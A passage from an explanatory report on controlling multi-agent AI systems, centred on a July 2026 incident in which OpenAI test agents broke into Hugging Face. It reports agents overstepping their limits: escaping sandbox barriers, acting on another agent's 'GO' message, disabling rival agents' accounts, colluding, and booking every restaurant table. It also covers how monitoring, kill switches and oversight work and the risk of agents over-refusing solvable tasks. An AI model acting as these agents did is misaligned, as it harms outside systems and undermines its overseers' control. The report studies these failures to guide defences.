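Agents' speed also determines whether people can supervise them. If 50 agents each request approval for ten actions an hour, and a supervisor needs two minutes per request, she can review only 30 of the 500 requests made each hour. To let her check everything, the company would have to slow the agents to about a seventeenth of their speed, which would remove much of the reason for using them. Reid and colleagues conclude that supervision has to rely more on automatic limits, because supervisors cannot keep up by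 reviewing agents' decisions one at a time.

A limit for each agent also fails if agents can start copies of themselves. The limit then has to cover all of one owner's agents together, which requires identifying each agent's owner.

### Rules of exchange

During the July attack, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system because this was outside its task. OpenAI recounts that another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, although the sender had no more authority than it did.

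A rule about identity could have made that message ineffective. Some of the agents signed their messages, but a signature shows only who wrote a message. The receiver also needs a list of who may authorise what, and has to follow it.

Reputation addresses the separate problem of whose information to believe. Anthropic found that some agents trusted a lying scout too much, while others ignored the only colleague who knew the decisive fact. A rule such as "believe only what a second agent confirms" protects against the liar but also makes agents disregard the colleague. Anthropic points out that human institutions distinguish between sources. Courts, for example, discount testimony from people with an interest in the outcome but protect a lone witness. Agents don't have courts to do this, and they usually have no reputation to lose.

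A track record would let agents make the same distinction. Suppose three agents report that a road is open and a fourth reports that it is closed. Open and closed are equally likely beforehand, and the agents' mistakes are unrelated. If each agent has been right 60% of the time, the odds are 2.25 to 1 that the road is open. If the fourth has instead been right 95% of the time, the odds are 5.6 to 1 that it is closed. If the first three are also copies that always make the same mistakes, their reports count as one, and the odds that the road is closed rise to about 13 to 1.

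This works only if someone eventually finds out who was right, and if agents keep their identities. An operator can discard an agent with a bad record and start a new one within seconds. Reid and colleagues note that the threat of dismissal therefore does not deter agents the way it deters employees, and they want an identifiable party to be accountable for each agent. Attaching the reputation to the owner makes a bad record harder to escape, but it puts newcomers at a disadvantage.

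Groups of agents also need rules for settling disputes. When Anthropic gave three agents incompatible instructions for rewriting the same program, they disabled one another's accounts and ran scripts that repeatedly shut down their rivals' programs. They could do this because they had administrator rights. Without those rights, they would have had fewer ways to attack one another, but they still could not have satisfied all three users. A rule that nobody changes the program until a human has chosen a programming language would address the dispute itself, but it would delay the work. The trial compared models and did not test rules, so it does not show how well such a rule would work.

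### The mix of models

A group of different models is less likely to make the same mistake together, which makes majority votes and second opinions more useful. The benefit is limited because different models still often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time.

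Suppose two different models check 1,000 invoices and both get the same 50 wrong. At the rate found in that evaluation, they would agree on the wrong amount for 30 of those invoices and disagree on only the other 20.

Mixing models also helps less if the agents discuss a question and give in to the majority. One remedy that Reid and colleagues list is a devil's advocate, an agent that argues against whatever the others believe. It can help a group abandon a shared error, but it may also argue the group out of a correct answer.

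The drawbacks include new kinds of misunderstanding, such as the one between models that had learned different rules for making way for ambulances. The extra models may also be weaker, which can make the whole team perform worse, as Kim and colleagues found for mixed teams with a coordinator.

### Training

Developers can change how an agent tends to behave around other agents. OpenAI is training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions, and to keep to their original task and permissions when they find exposed passwords or meet persuasive agents. It is also making more use of graders that judge how an agent works on a task as well as whether it completes it. These graders reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken and then stopping or asking for clarification.

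This training addresses two causes of the July attack: agents kept trying to solve tasks that seemed impossible, and they adopted goals from one another. The evidence that it will work is still indirect. Some agents that found the message board in July refused to take part, even though they had not had this training. One of them saw that others were breaking into Hugging Face and reasoned, "clearly unethical. We won't." So the agents already had the tendency OpenAI wants to strengthen, but not reliably.

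An agent that has learned to stop may also give up on tasks it could have solved. Suppose the 198 unsolved tasks in the hacking test are impossible, the other 700 are solvable, and an agent identifies 90% of each kind correctly. It would then stop on about 178 impossible tasks and 70 solvable ones, so 28% of its stops would be mistakes.

More distrust could also make agents even less willing to listen to the only agent that has important information. OpenAI's stated aim is narrower than general distrust, because an agent can refuse another agent's orders and still consider the information it provides. It is an open question whether training can make agents refuse such orders without also making them disregard the information.

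### The authority to stop

Someone also needs the power to stop the whole group when the other controls fail. This can work even against a failure that nobody foresaw, as long as someone notices it in time and the order reaches every agent. Reaching every agent is harder than it sounds. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the model family behind the attack by 23 July, but six days later it had to shut down another version it had since identified.

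OpenAI has since built a central system that tracks its research models and can stop them. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that this system connects every research workload in which a model produces output, and halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. If the system itself fails, the models' output stops too, which interrupts research but prevents the models from running without a way to stop them.

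Most of the delay comes before the decision to pause the agents. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Together, these steps can take an hour. At the rate of their first three hours, the agents on the July message board would have posted about 400 messages in that time.

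An hour would still have been soon enough in July, because the attack took days to develop, but it would be far too long for a system that can fail as fast as the Iberian power grid. The rule also means stopping in doubtful cases, so researchers will sometimes lose time to false alarms.

### What OpenAI changed after July 2026

OpenAI first limited contact by cutting its research sandboxes off from outside networks and removing the shared package server from them. It then allowed other work to resume case by case. Code from high-risk models now has to run in a virtual machine behind two separate network barriers, designed so that agents that break through one still face the other.

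For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. In August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company acknowledged great cost and delays to its research. In October it described frontier training as resuming with stronger defences.

Monitoring programs that examine the agents' reasoning and actions did not cover the hacking test in July. OpenAI now requires them for all reinforcement learning and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. By November the company monitored all internal tool use by its models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

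The rules for responding to incidents also changed. Under the new plan, unauthorised coordination between agents or between test runs is one of the signs that staff may have to escalate. The plan will also specify who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

OpenAI has also moved towards more documentation and outside scrutiny. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement-learning run before they continue it. In November, OpenAI began letting four outside organisations assess its models and safeguards from within, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes. One of them, METR, had investigated the July attack.

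It is too early to say how well these controls work. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had improved its monitors with that incident in mind, so this does not show how they would handle an unfamiliar kind of failure. In *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026), researchers warned that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents. OpenAI seems to agree, since its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes an approach that combines sandboxes with alignment tests, monitoring and further protections for models in public use.

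### Where an owner's reach ends

OpenAI could make these changes because it owned the agents, the server and the test. Reid and colleagues' report for the Australian government distinguishes three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

- Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent and can change the whole system.
- Under federated governance, several organisations deploy agents in a shared environment and follow common rules. They agree on these rules themselves or accept those of a mediating party.
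- In open environments, agents meet without a central authority. They distrust one another by default, although their owners can voluntarily adopt common standards.

In one of the report's examples, a contractor asks a company's chatbot for a flight to Sydney and two nights in a hotel. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text, without specifying the departure airport or travel class. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport.

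If the company owns both agents, it can easily fix this by replacing the text with a form that has fields for the departure airport and the class. The booking agent then asks for more information if a field is empty. Reid and colleagues call this a structured handoff and consider it one of the most effective technical controls. They cite a study in which misunderstandings and other coordination problems between agents caused about a third of the failures in multi-agent systems.

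Now suppose the booking agent belongs to a travel agency, and both companies use the same platform. The contractor's company can fill in every field of its own requests, but it cannot reprogram the agency's agent. It has to persuade the platform to make the form compulsory for everyone. If the agency earns a commission on expensive seats, it may prefer its agent to keep guessing. The misunderstanding then becomes a conflict of interest, which the platform has to settle.

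If the chatbot instead finds a booking agent on the open web, there is no platform to appeal to, and the company may not know who runs the agent. The company can still add safeguards on its own side, for example a program that blocks payment unless the booking matches the contractor's request. This prevents the loss, but the contractor still has no flight, and the booking agent can make the same mistake with its next customer.

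The six controls shrink in a similar way:

| Control | One owner | Several owners under agreed rules | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cut any link | Ask the platform to close a link | Withdraw one's own agents or block others |
| Speed | Limit every agent | Agree on limits for everyone | Limit one's own agents and incoming requests |
| Rules of exchange | Set them | Negotiate them | Follow voluntary standards |
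| Mix of models | Choose all the models | Choose one's own and ask about the rest | Choose one's own |
| Training | Train or select every agent | Train or select one's own, and set entry tests together | Train or select one's own |
| Authority to stop | Stop everything | Stop one's own agents and ask the platform to suspend others | Stop one's own agents |

An organisation can lose some of its control without noticing. If a customer sends an AI agent to talk to a company's service agent, the company no longer governs every agent in the system. Reid and colleagues found in mid-2026 that customers were starting to do this. Agents used by different employees within a company can also interact through shared documents, calendars or code. Few of the organisations that Reid and colleagues consulted had deliberately connected several agents, so many may not think of themselves as running a multi-agent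 system.

The July attack shows what can happen when agents cross from one tier to another. OpenAI was the sole owner of the system in its hacking test, but Hugging Face was dealing with unknown agents from outside. Hugging Face could replace exposed passwords and access keys, tighten the controls on its own servers, and report the attack to law enforcement, as its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect its own agents to it until 20 July. For several days, Hugging Face could defend itself but had no authority over the agents, while OpenAI could have stopped them but did not know what they had done.

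Requiring agents to identify their owners would probably not have closed this gap, because the July agents used other people's accounts and passwords. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, companies that offer AI services, and users to secure the systems they control. If everyone had done this, the agents would have had fewer ways in. But securing each system would not prevent the failures that arise between secure systems. The booking agent on the open web, for example, could misunderstand a request even if nobody had broken into anything.

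### Better rules or better agents?

Researchers disagree about whether to focus on the rules for how agents interact or on the agents themselves. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues favour the rules. They argue that many dangers arise when one agent's output becomes another's input, so researchers should find which conditions of interaction produce a harmful pattern and redesign them.

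*Institutional AI* (2026), a related proposal that Pierucci also contributed to, adds enforcement. It places agents under a public rulebook, called a governance graph, that sets out the allowed conduct, the penalties for violations, and how an offender can return to good standing. A program applies the rulebook and keeps a permanent record of its decisions.

The proposal's supporters tested it in a simulated market where sellers decide how much to produce and can push up prices by all producing less. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs without the rulebook and in 5.6% of 90 runs with it. Telling the sellers not to collude, without penalties, made no reliable difference.

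A penalty works on a profit-seeking seller even if it has no scruples. If collusion earns the seller an extra $100 a round and the program detects it one time in four, any penalty above $400 makes collusion unprofitable on average. If the program detects it only one time in twenty, the penalty has to exceed $2,000. The method therefore depends on detection. It also requires that offenders can't escape the penalty by returning under a new name.

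Rules are also useful when every agent behaves well. The restaurant assistants that reserved every table were loyal to their users. Agrawal and colleagues showed that agents that wait for human approval when working alone may not wait when working together. Anthropic likewise concludes that neither greater intelligence nor the alignment of individual agents naturally leads to coordination.

One argument for improving the agents rather than imposing rules on them is that rules need someone to enforce them, and open environments lack an enforcer. An agent's training goes with it wherever it is used. Enforcement software can also be attacked. In July the agents broke through the barriers meant to confine them, and agents with no tendency to cheat would have been unlikely to try.

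Experiments also support this view. In Anthropic's trials, switching to a different model was enough to turn lasting conflicts into truces, and changing the training ended cartels. The collusion experiment in *Institutional AI* does not refute this view, because it compared enforced rules with an instruction, which may be much weaker than training.

Advocates of better agents can also answer the restaurant example, since an assistant that cared about other diners as well as its user would book one table. But if another developer sells an assistant that books twenty, people who want to be sure of a table will choose that one. A register that limits each party to one table removes this advantage, so considerate assistants can compete.

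Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a well-aligned agent. If the term covers only how an agent serves its own user, aligned agents are clearly not enough. If it also covers how the agent behaves among other agents, better agents could prevent many more failures, but developers would need the kind of experiments on interactions that *Agentic Microphysics* recommends to learn which situations to train them for.

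Even then, no developer can train everyone else's agents. OpenAI expects that many models from other developers, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as those behind the July attack. Anyone can retrain an open model to remove its good behaviour. A platform can exclude or penalise such an agent however it was trained, but on the open internet, the people it deals with may have only their own defences.
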